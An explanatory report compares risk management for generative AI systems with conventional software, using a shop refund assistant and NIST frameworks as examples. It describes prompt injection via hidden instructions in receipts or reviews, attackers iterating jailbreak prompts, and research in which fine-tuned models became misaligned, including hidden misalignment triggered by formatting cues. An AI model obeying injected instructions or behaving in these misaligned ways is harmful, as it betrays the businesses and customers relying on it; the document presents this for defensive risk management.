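# Risk management for generative AI systems and how it differs from risk management for conventional software

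## What risk management is and what a generative AI system is

Risk management is how an organisation identifies what could go wrong, judges how likely and how bad each possibility is, reduces the risks that matter and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Banks, airlines, hospitals and software companies all do this, and organisations that build or use generative AI, which produces text, images, code or actions, need to do it too. They start from methods developed in older fields. Voluntary standards describe the process, though several jurisdictions now require parts of it by law.

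### Risk, safeguards and tolerance

*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of the probability of a harmful event and the severity of the harm. It is an influential voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

Suppose a family has a toddler and a steep staircase, and without any safeguards the child has a 1 in 20 chance of a serious fall within a year. This is the inherent risk. The parents then fit a gate at the top of the stairs as a safeguard, which is any measure that lowers the probability or severity of harm. A thick carpet at the bottom would also be a safeguard, because it would make a fall less harmful, though no less likely. If the gate prevents nine falls in ten, the chance of a serious fall drops to 1 in 200. This is the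 residual risk, which remains because visitors leave gates open and toddlers learn to open latches.

A risk of 1 in 200 is acceptable if it is within the parents' risk tolerance, the most risk they have decided to accept. If their tolerance is 1 in 1,000, the gate alone is not enough. NIST lists four ways to respond to a risk: mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept it. The parents could mitigate the risk further with a self-closing latch, or avoid it by moving to a flat without stairs. Transferring a risk usually means insuring against it, which pays for the harm but does not prevent it. The parents could also accept 1 in 200, but they should then acknowledge that they have raised their tolerance.

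Recording probability and severity separately, rather than only their product, helps an organisation distinguish between risks with the same average loss. A 1 in 10 chance of losing $1,000 and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of losing $100 million both have an average loss of $100, but a small company would survive the smaller loss and not the larger.

Few organisations state their risk tolerance as plainly as the parents did. NIST does not prescribe one, because acceptable risk depends heavily on the use and the setting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on the most capable AI systems, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for it. It notes that AI companies often set their tolerance implicitly, through their policies and habits. Some state it as marginal risk, which is how much a new model adds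 to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose. In the staircase example, the parents would be asking only whether the new house is more dangerous than the old one.

NIST also defines residual risk in two ways in the same document. One definition, which NIST takes from a vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is the risk remaining after treatment. The other, in NIST's list of actions, is the sum of all unmitigated risks. Read literally, the second definition excludes the risk that a child falls because someone left the gate open, since the gate is a mitigation. The ISO definition includes that risk and is safer to use.

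### How organisations manage risk in conventional software

Programmers write the behaviour of conventional software as explicit instructions, so risk management begins by stating what those instructions must achieve. For example, an online shop building a refund feature might require that no refund exceed the original payment.

The team then does threat modelling. It diagrams how data moves between the customer's browser, the shop's server and the bank, and considers what an attacker or a fault could do at each point. For example, someone might alter the refund amount on its way to the server. The team therefore adds a requirement that the server look up the original payment and ignore any figure from the browser.

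A programmer writes the code, and a colleague reads it before it goes into the product, a step called code review. Tests then check the code against the specification, the written description of what the feature should do. One test enters a payment of £40 and a refund request for £50, and passes only if the software refuses the refund. Other tests request refunds of exactly £40, zero and a negative amount, or a second refund on the same order. Because the instructions are fixed, a test that passes today will normally pass tomorrow unless someone changes the code or something it depends on.

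Some flaws get through anyway. When a customer or a security researcher reports one, the team rates its severity, often on a scale from 0 to 10, and fixes the most serious flaws first. A flaw that would let anyone empty the shop's account takes priority over a misspelt label. To patch a flaw, a programmer finds and corrects the faulty lines, adds a test for that flaw and runs all the old tests again. Patches can also cause damage, and in July 2025 NIST proposed updates to its catalogue of security controls to make them more secure and reliable. Patches fall under change control, which requires every change to the live system to have a recorded request, an approval and a way to restore the previous version. The draft security handbook for executives that NIST (2026) released for comment in October still covers configuration management, the practice of keeping track of a system's settings and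 versions, alongside risk management and incident response.

An organisation records all this information in a risk register, a list of its identified risks with the cause, estimate, owner and safeguards for each. The shop's entry for excess refunds might give tampering with the amount as the cause, the head of payments as the owner, and the server-side check and a daily refund limit as the safeguards, with an estimate of the risk before and after they are applied. Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft guideline for NIST, treats technology risk registers as input to a risk profile for the whole enterprise. NIST's bulletin announcing the draft, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), explains that executives can compare technology risks with other risks only if both are expressed in financial, mission and reputational terms.

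### How a generative model becomes a system

Nobody writes out the behaviour of a generative model line by line. It comes from data, through a process that Bengio and colleagues divide into stages. (Their term is "general-purpose AI", a category that overlaps heavily with generative AI but also takes in such things as models that predict the structure of proteins.)

Developers first collect an immense number of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful material. They then pre-train the model on what remains. For a language model, the training program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model repeatedly assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. An untrained model's probabilities after "the shop refunded the customer's" are more or less random. The program compares them with the token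 that actually came next and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, to make that token more probable. Over billions or trillions of examples, the weights come to reflect grammar, facts, styles of argument and much else. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

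Post-training shapes that behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples, such as a large collection of radiological images for a medical use. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others. The reward may be based on human raters' preferences or on an automatic check, such as a program that confirms a mathematical answer is correct. Developers usually alternate between this training and testing until the results meet their specifications.

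When someone uses a trained language model, the software around it runs the model, picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats these steps until the answer is complete. The choice of token is usually partly random, so the same question can produce different answers. NIST's companion volume on generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), attributes confabulation (false output presented confidently) to this design. A model that reproduces the statistical patterns of its training data will often produce true statements, but it will sometimes produce false ones in the same tone.

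A generative AI system is a model together with the prompts, tools, data and filters around it. Customers need such a system to use the model. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

The online shop could replace its refund form with such a system. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. An input filter, often a smaller model, checks the message for abuse or attempts at manipulation. The shop's software then assembles a prompt, the text that the model will continue. The prompt contains the shop's standing instructions ("be polite; offer refunds only under the attached policy"), the customer's message, and data retrieved from the shop's databases, here the refund policy and the order record. The model may respond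 with text for the customer or with a request to use a tool, such as the function that issues refunds. If it requests the refund, ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt, and the model produces a reply. An output filter checks the reply before the customer sees it.

Bengio and colleagues use "scaffolding" to mean additional software that lets a model plan ahead, pursue goals and act on the world. With enough scaffolding and access to tools such as a web browser, the system becomes an AI agent and can carry out tasks that take many steps.

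Much of this assistant is still conventional software. The shop can write a requirement for the refund function, review its code and test it with £40 and £50, as before. But it cannot review in the same way the part that turns an angry message about a kettle into a refund request.

### Developers and deployers

The shop almost certainly did not train the model. The organisation that trains a model is its developer, and an organisation that uses the model, in a product or in its own work, is a deployer. The same company is often both. When a developer uses its own model within the company, sometimes before release, this is called internal deployment. A company that fine-tunes another organisation's model on its own data falls between the two.

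The distinction matters because each side knows things the other doesn't. A developer knows, at least in part, what data went into the model and how it performed in tests, but often doesn't know how customers will use it. The shop knows its customers and its refund policy but has never seen the training data. NIST adds that the developer may measure risk by methods that don't match the deployer's, or may not disclose them, and that deployers may not notice that their use carries risks the developer never considered. NIST says all parties share responsibility, which is true but doesn't specify which tests the shop should run itself.

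### Four components and NIST's four functions

The leading standards differ more in vocabulary than in substance. Bengio and colleagues divide risk management into four parts: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, mitigating them, and governing the whole process. The international standards divide it similarly. According to *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026), ISO/IEC 23894 gives techniques for identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating AI risks, while ISO/IEC 42001, against which organisations can be certified, covers policy, roles, objectives and continuous improvement. NIST's four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

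| Component | What the organisation does | Closest NIST function |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Finds and describes what could cause harm, how, and to whom | Map |
| Analyse and evaluate | Estimates probability and severity, and compares the result with its tolerance | Measure, with parts in Map and Manage |
| Mitigate | Ranks the risks, then selects and applies safeguards | Manage |
| Govern | Assigns responsibility and ties decisions about risk to the organisation's aims | Govern |

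For the refund assistant, Map means writing down what the assistant is for, who will use it, which parts come from other companies and what could go wrong, and then making a first decision on whether to build it. Measure means testing it before launch and regularly afterwards, with some reviewers who did not build it, and recording any risk the shop cannot measure. Under Manage, the shop ranks the risks, chooses its responses, documents the residual risk and makes sure someone can switch the assistant off. Govern covers matters that outlast any one product, such as an inventory of AI systems, staff training and executive responsibility for decisions about risk.

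The match is not exact. NIST puts a first estimate of likelihood and magnitude under Map, although estimating these is already part of analysis. It also has organisations document their risk tolerance under Map, which many would expect under Govern. Comparing residual risk with tolerance falls under Measure, but deciding whether to go ahead falls under Manage. Monitoring has no function of its own and appears in both Measure and Manage.

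These steps don't follow a fixed sequence. NIST expects most users to set up Govern, start on Map and then go on to Measure or Manage, returning to earlier work as the system and its uses change. Bengio and colleagues likewise place governance at the core because the other components depend on it. For example, someone must have the authority to act on a bad test result. NIST divides its four functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, which it says are not a checklist. An organisation may choose among them according to its resources. A small shop and a large bank can therefore both use the framework, but two organisations that say they follow it may have done very different things.

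### Where NIST's framework stands

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to develop the framework. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, according to its web page *AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST had not then measured whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy, and it left that to its future work. It also warned that using the framework would not by itself create the accountability and incentives that risk management needs. It promised a formal review no later than 2028.

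Version 1.0 covers all kinds of AI, including systems that only classify or predict. The companion volume on generative AI followed on 26 July 2024, under an executive order from President Biden. It is what NIST calls a profile, which applies the four functions to a particular setting or technology. In it, NIST describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and suggests actions against them, mainly in governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure and tracing where content came from. NIST included only risks that already had empirical evidence in mid-2024 and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems, a limit that matters more with each new generation of models.

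On 7 April 2026 NIST released a concept note for another profile, on critical infrastructure. NIST's framework page has a notice that version 1.0 is under revision. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) announced a draft of the successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, and asked for public comment. The picture in the announcement shows the same four functions as version 1.0.

SI stands for super intelligence, which elsewhere usually means AI far more capable than people. NIST appears to use the term more broadly. Its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last modified in September 2026, describes general work on research, testing, guidelines and standards, under a banner with icons for health, energy, cars and manufacturing. The October bulletin on technology risk lists super intelligence as a discipline alongside cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains.

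## Why methods built for conventional software fall short

The shop's new refund assistant does the same job as its old refund form, but the shop cannot check it in the same way. Code review, tests, threat models and patches all rely on assumptions about software, and a generative system weakens or breaks every one of them. They assume that someone can write down correct behaviour, that the same input gives the same output, and that inputs and uses have limits. They also assume that engineers can change one component without disturbing the rest, that the system keeps instructions apart from data, and that a local patch can fix a fault.

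Appendix B of NIST's AI framework lists 14 ways in which AI risks are new or greater than those of traditional software. A few, such as the environmental impact of the computing, have little to do with checking a system, but most of the others relate to one of the six assumptions.

### A written specification of correct behaviour

Any programmer can turn the requirement "no refund may exceed the original payment" into a test, and two testers will agree on the result. For the assistant, the shop might write "give the customer an accurate and helpful answer", and two careful testers could disagree about whether a reply meets that requirement. NIST notes that the ground truth, the correct answer to compare an output with, may not exist or may not be available.

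Testers therefore use a rubric and a judge to apply it, often a second language model. The result then depends partly on the judge. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored one set of model outputs repeatedly with different judge settings. The share that counted as misaligned (roughly, malicious or harmful) ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the threshold counted. A company with a tolerance of 5% could pass or fail the same outputs. They also audited a deception benchmark whose makers reported 97.1% agreement with human graders, and found that 18% of its scenarios lacked the facts needed to tell whether the model had lied.

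Scoring can go wrong even when a correct answer exists. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) gave a model 1,319 school mathematics problems and applied three rules for finding the final number to the same saved answers. Measured accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37% depending on the rule. In another run, accuracy was only 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens per answer, because the model had no room to finish, compared with 93.18% with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

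The shop can still write strict requirements for anything ordinary code can check, such as the size of a refund. For the rest, it needs a rubric with worked examples, people who check a sample of the judge's scores, and a record of the exact test settings. Conventional projects also have vague requirements, such as "the site should be easy to use," so the difference is one of degree, but vague requirements cover most of what the assistant does.

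### Repeatable output

Because the choice of tokens is partly random, the same customer question can get a correct answer one day and an invented policy the next. Engineers control the randomness with a setting called temperature. Even at zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, the output often isn't repeatable in practice.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, explains the main reason a model can respond differently to the same prompt even when random sampling is turned off. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch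 affects the order in which the chips add numbers. One customer's answer can therefore depend on how many others are using the server at the time. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or version of the chips also changes responses. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, are especially sensitive, because a small rounding difference early on can change all the steps that follow.

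When Verma changed only the software component that computes attention (how strongly each token affects the others), the generated text changed on 39% to 55% of prompts. Different wording need not mean a worse answer, but accuracy and safety can change too. Verma cites a 2026 survey that ran identical weights on five programs. Across them, accuracy on mathematics problems varied by 16.6 percentage points, and the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) varied by 8.9 points. A developer's safety results may therefore not hold for a deployer that runs the same model on other software.

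Engineers can remove this kind of variation, but doing so slows the model down. Thinking Machines Lab wrote versions of the key calculations that don't depend on batch size, and obtained identical outputs in 1,000 runs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) therefore describes exact repeatability as a "tractable engineering problem". The lab's first version ran 61.5% slower than normal. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% in SGLang, a program for running language models. Generative AI and conventional software thus differ in repeatability by degree, and the slowdown is worth accepting when, say, the shop needs to reproduce an incident.

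Getting the same reply to the same input is less useful in a generative AI system than in conventional software. A shop could make its AI assistant give the same reply to "my kettle arrived broken" every time and still not know how it would reply to "the kettle was broken when it came". The shop needs to test each situation in several wordings, many times each, and record how often the assistant fails.

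### A bounded set of inputs and uses

The old form accepted an order number and an amount, while the assistant accepts any text. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ different 20-word messages. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test.

Conventional programs can also have too many inputs to test individually, but testers can read the code to find groups of inputs that the program handles the same way. If the code only checks whether a refund exceeds the £40 payment, every refund above £40 follows the same path, and one test with £50 can stand for all of them. Language models accept more possible inputs, but the more fundamental difference is that nobody can sort messages into groups and know that the model will treat every message in a group alike.

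The assistant's possible uses are just as open. Customers could use the refund form only to ask for a refund, but they may ask the assistant whether a cracked kettle is safe to use or whether they can sue. NIST's list of differences between AI and conventional software includes the difficulty of deciding what to test and the danger that training data never matched the intended use or has since gone out of date. The shop should still do threat modelling and list the uses and misuses it can foresee, but it should expect customers to find others.

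### What 1,000 clean tests prove

The shop cannot test every message, so it has to sample. Suppose it runs the assistant on 1,000 real customer messages chosen at random and finds no failures.

If the assistant fails on a share p of all messages, it has a probability of 1 − p of passing one random test, and of (1 − p)ⁿ of passing n independent tests. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

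(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. For 1,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%.

At a million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures daily. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot rule out 3,000. The shop would need about three million tests without a failure to bring the bound down to one failure a day. One failure among the 1,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.47%.

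This calculation assumes the judge catches every failure. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 0.6%, or 6,000 failures a day. The sample must also resemble later use, and it will probably miss rare situations. Suppose one message in 10,000 comes from a customer injured by a faulty product. A random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no such message, yet a million uses a day would include about 100 of them. The shop should therefore test rare but serious situations separately, with a large enough sample of each.

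The bound does not hold against attackers, because they do not choose prompts at random. Suppose only one prompt in a billion gets the assistant to grant an undeserved refund. A thousand random tests would have about one chance in a million of including such a prompt. An attacker, however, reads each reply, rewords the prompt and tries again, perhaps using a program to automate the search. After finding a prompt that works, the attacker can send it a thousand times or publish it. Nearly all of the attacker's messages may then succeed, even though the failure rate for ordinary customers is still one in a billion.

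Randomness helps the attacker too. A prompt that works on only 1% of tries has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 tries. More random sampling is a poor defence against this. The shop needs red-teaming, in which people or programs search for failures as an attacker would, and it needs to record how much effort they put in. If they find nothing, the shop has learned only that those testers could not break the system with that much effort.

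### Separable components

When the shop rewrites its delivery-cost calculator, it does not expect refunds to change, because the two functions share little code and engineers can trace what they do share. A model's weights are not divided by function in this way, so fine-tuning on delivery questions adjusts numbers that also help produce answers about refunds. NIST warns that changes during training, whether intentional or not, may fundamentally alter a system's performance.

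In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effects of fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic programming tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws without warning the user. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the published study, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of questions unrelated to programming around 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers suggested that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

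They also trained some models on secure code and others on insecure code that users had explicitly requested for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that neither group became broadly misaligned on the original questions. This suggests that the context of the insecure code mattered as well as the code itself.

Other kinds of bad data have a similar effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4o to generate 6,000 questions in each of eight further domains, including health, law and car maintenance. They generated correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers, fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set, and graded the copies on 44 other prompts. The copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, while those trained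 on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. When a user asked how to make money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The effect also appeared without bad examples to copy, when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports similar rates of misaligned answers from three models, fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data respectively. On 168 prompts from outside those domains, with eight replies to each, the rates were 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%.

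The evidence on text written by people is less clear. Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment from such data only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from an online forum. Both the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted ones caused more. The misalignment also varied between test questions.

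The size of the effect varies widely between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They used a scale on which 0 means that fine-tuning made no difference and 1 means the worst possible result. Average scores ran from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear link to model size. Fine-tuning on insecure code, the original trigger, produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 across the models on Betley's eight standard questions, but the score for discrimination rose to 0.18. The extreme scores call for some caution because the fine-tuning method may have reached less of Qwen's unusual architecture. Ministral lost nearly seven percentage points on general ability tests, so some of its bad answers may reflect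 damage to its general abilities.

Some researchers doubt that bad examples explain the whole effect. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on odd but harmless data and found that 5.88% of its coherent answers were misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% after training on toilet humour. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data, such as the length of the answers.

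These objections matter a great deal for explaining the effect but make little difference to risk management, and the harmless-data result, if anything, makes the problem worse. Because a team cannot predict from its training examples which behaviours will shift, it should rerun the whole evaluation after any fine-tuning, including topics absent from the new data. Changes to tangled conventional code also break things in unexpected places, so the side effects themselves differ only in degree.

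### Instructions kept apart from data

Many databases take commands in a language called SQL. When a customer enters order number 1234, a carelessly written program pastes the entry into a command such as "show order 1234" and sends the whole text to the database. An attacker can instead enter "1234" followed by a command to delete every order, and the database may run both. Programmers prevent this attack, called SQL injection, with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the customer's entry separately so that the database never treats the entry as a command.

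Prompt injection looks similar. The refund assistant's prompt mixes the shop's instructions with text from outside. A customer might attach a receipt with a hidden instruction to ignore the policy and approve the claim, and the model may follow it. An attacker can also do this without talking to the assistant, by planting text in a product review that the software later adds to the prompt.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it leads engineers to expect a similar fix. A database handles commands and data differently, and a parameterised query enforces the separation. A language model receives a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. Developers can label part of the sequence as data, train the model to prioritise genuine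 instructions, or scan incoming text for attacks. These measures make attacks harder, but none guarantees that the model will not treat data as an instruction. SQL injection first appeared in the 1990s, peaked around 2010 and is now rare, but David C sees a good chance that prompt injection will never have an equally complete fix.

He prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they should assume that the trick will sometimes work and limit the damage it can do.

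For the shop, this means assuming that anyone who can get text into the prompt can use any tool the model can use. If the refund function accepts any amount and any bank account, an attacker might empty the shop's account. If ordinary code allows only one refund per order, capped at the original payment and sent to the original card, the attacker can at worst get an undeserved refund on a real purchase. David C also recommends giving a model no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model. Shops already manage human clerks in much the same way, capping the refunds that one clerk can approve because a clerk may believe a false story.

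### Faults that a local patch can fix

Suppose a shop's AI assistant promises a refund after the 30-day limit has passed. In conventional software, a programmer would correct the faulty line of code, but the model has no such line. The shop can add a sentence to the prompt, block similar requests with a filter, or ask the developer for a version fine-tuned on corrected examples. Any of these may correct the reported error without fixing the underlying fault. Blocking known phrases is especially weak against attackers, who can keep rewording a request.

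Experiments on emergent misalignment show that an apparently successful fix can be misleading. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on benign examples. After 200 examples, they no longer found any misalignment in their tests. Rao and colleagues at first saw recovery after 40 examples, but this rapid recovery largely disappeared once they made the good and bad answers similar in length.

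Dubiński and colleagues tested whether such fixes remove misalignment or only hide it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. On the standard questions, misalignment fell almost to zero. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, which resembled the insecure code used in training. The rate rose about tenfold, to a still-low 0.41%.

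Diluting the bad data left misalignment that ordinary prompts rarely revealed. After training on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% benign conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when instructed to format its answers as code. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

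Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour look expected, so that the model does not learn it as normal. In one test, a model trained without such an instruction identified itself as Hitler in 31% of answers when questions had a particular format. When the training examples included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", the rate fell to 1% or less in seven of ten models. Repeating that instruction after training brought the rate close to 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters led models to identify as Hitler at substantial rates. The researchers still consider all three methods potentially useful, since they often lower the overall rate of bad behaviour.

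A team should therefore treat every fix as a new version of the system, rerun the full evaluation, and add tests that resemble both the original failure and the data that may have caused it. A deployer rarely knows what was in the training data, so it does not know which cues to test. It also may not control when the developer updates the model. It can use the conventional remedy of rolling back if it still has the previous model, prompt and settings.

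Research on models' internal workings may eventually make repairs more local. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. This is closer to locating a software bug, but it doesn't let engineers confirm that a correction affects only what it should, as they often can by reading code. For now, the lack of a dependable local patch makes generative AI different in kind from conventional software.

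### How much of the old approach survives

Some experts think people exaggerate these differences. While NIST was preparing its framework in 2021, Andrew Grotto, Gregory Falco and Iliana Maifeld-Carucci urged it to presume that AI risks are extensions of other technological risks "unless proven otherwise". Grotto, who had helped to guide NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, pointed out in Stanford HAI's *How Unique Are the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2021) that credit scores carried a risk of racial and gender bias long before lenders used AI, and that the law already had ways to assign liability for automated systems. He also expected companies to embed AI in their existing systems, and thought a separate process for AI risk would make little sense there.

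That last argument still holds. Most of the refund assistant is conventional software, and the best protection against prompt injection is a few lines of ordinary code in the refund function. Access control still determines who may change the prompt or give the model a new tool, and secure development practices still apply to the tools. Logging matters more now, since an attacker usually needs several attempts and failed tool calls can give an early warning. NIST likewise says that existing approaches to privacy and cybersecurity apply to AI, and refers organisations to its frameworks for both and for secure software development.

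Grotto and his colleagues accepted that some conventional practices do not carry over to AI, and wanted NIST to begin by finding the gaps. Cataloguing flaws for vendors to patch, for example, fitted AI badly because the weakness may lie in how a model learns. In Appendix B, NIST names five gaps in the guidance that existed before 2023. The guidance did not adequately manage harmful bias or confront the risks of generative AI. It did not fully cover attacks specific to machine learning, such as copying a model by querying it or working out whose records were in its training data. It also did not account for the many ways into an AI system, or for models that organisations obtain from others and adapt to new purposes. NIST has since begun to fill some of these gaps. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), a draft open for comment until 18 December, sets out a separate vocabulary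 for attacks on AI systems and defences against them.

Grotto's presumption is a good starting point for everything around the model, but it fails for the model itself. How much this matters depends on the harm. Ordinary code can often stop the assistant from taking a harmful action, such as paying out money. But when the harm comes from what the assistant says, as when it tells a customer that a cracked kettle is safe to use, there may be no rule that ordinary code can check.

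| Assumption | How a generative system breaks it | What to do instead | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Most replies have no single correct answer, and scores depend on the judge | Put hard limits in code; use a rubric for the rest and have people check the judge | Degree |
| Repeatable output | Random choices, server load and serving software change the text | Repeat tests in several wordings and report failure rates; pay for repeatability where needed | Degree |
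| Bounded inputs and uses | A passed test does not guarantee success on similar messages | Sample real use and calculate a bound; test rare, serious cases separately; red-team against attackers | Kind |
| Separable components | Fine-tuning on one topic can change behaviour on others | Rerun the whole evaluation after every change | Degree |
| Instructions apart from data | The model reads both as one sequence of tokens | Limit tools and privileges with ordinary code; drop the use if the residual risk is too high | Kind |
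| Local patches | A fix can pass the standard tests and leave the fault in place | Treat each fix as a new version, test it with related cues and keep the old version available | Kind |

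## Finding the risks

The risks of conventional software follow largely from its function. The shop's old refund form could do little harm beyond paying too much, paying the wrong person or failing to pay. A generative AI system can cause harm in many more ways because it accepts almost any request. For example, it may invent a fact, or it may work perfectly and help a fraudster write a convincing email. Running models for millions of people also takes a great deal of energy, even when the uses are harmless. And since many products share the same few models, one weakness can appear in a hospital and a bank at the same time.

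*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to identify risks: consulting existing lists, and asking experts and the people affected open-ended questions.

### Twelve known risks

The most widely used list of generative AI risks is in NIST's 2024 companion volume, which names twelve. A footnote suggests grouping them by source.

| Source | Risk | What can go wrong |
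|---|---|---|
| Model failure | Confabulation | The system confidently presents false content |
| Model failure | Dangerous, violent or hateful content | It produces threats or hate speech, or recommends self-harm or crime |
| Model failure | Harmful bias or homogenization | It treats some groups worse, works badly in some languages or gives everyone much the same output |
| Model failure | Value chain and component integration | The system includes data, models or software from outside suppliers that nobody vetted properly |
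| Human misuse | CBRN information or capabilities | It makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons easier to develop |
| Human misuse | Information integrity | It makes false or misleading content easier to produce and spread |
| Human misuse | Information security | It helps attackers find and exploit software flaws, and is itself open to attack |
| Human misuse | Obscene, degrading or abusive content | People use it to make sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent |
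| Human misuse | Human-AI configuration | People rely on it too much, avoid it without good reason or become emotionally entangled with it |
| Effects on society | Environmental impacts | Training and running models uses a lot of energy |
| Effects on society | Intellectual property | It copies protected work or exposes trade secrets |
| All three | Data privacy | It leaks personal information or works it out from other data |

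Data privacy is in all three groups because privacy harms can begin in different ways. A model may repeat personal details that it memorised in training, which is a failure of the model. A stalker may use a model to work out someone's address from scattered posts, which is misuse. And because most developers don't disclose their data sources, people cannot tell whether their personal data went into training, which is a problem for society.

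Other risks also fit more than one group. NIST puts human-AI configuration under misuse, but a tired doctor who believes a false summary isn't misusing the system in the ordinary sense. That mistake could involve confabulation by the model, over-reliance by the doctor and a supplier that never shared its test results. The groups are useful prompts for finding risks but less useful for counting them, because a team may count one incident three times or assume that another team is handling it.

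### How risks with the same name differ

NIST also describes four dimensions along which risks vary. Consider confabulation in a system that summarises patient records for hospital doctors.

Risks can arise at any stage of a system's lifecycle, including design, development, deployment, operation and decommissioning. For example, a hospital might retire a generative AI system and find that doctors have copied its false statements into permanent records.

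**Scope.** A risk may concern one model or system, one use, or a whole ecosystem of organisations. If most hospitals use the same model, they may all get the same kind of error. NIST calls this dependence on one model an algorithmic monoculture.

**Source.** The cause may be the model's design or training, its inputs, its outputs, human behaviour, or the way people and the system interact.

Harms can develop at different speeds. A false statement about an allergy can injure a patient within minutes, while over several years doctors might lose the habit of reading the original notes.

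The hospital can use these dimensions to decide who can act. It cannot retrain the model, but it can control which notes the model receives and how much time doctors have to check the result.

### Describing the system and its uses

Before looking for risks, the hospital should write down what the system is for, who will use it, which data it receives, which parts come from suppliers and what people will do with its output. In this case, an emergency doctor will read a one-page summary of a patient's past notes before deciding on treatment.

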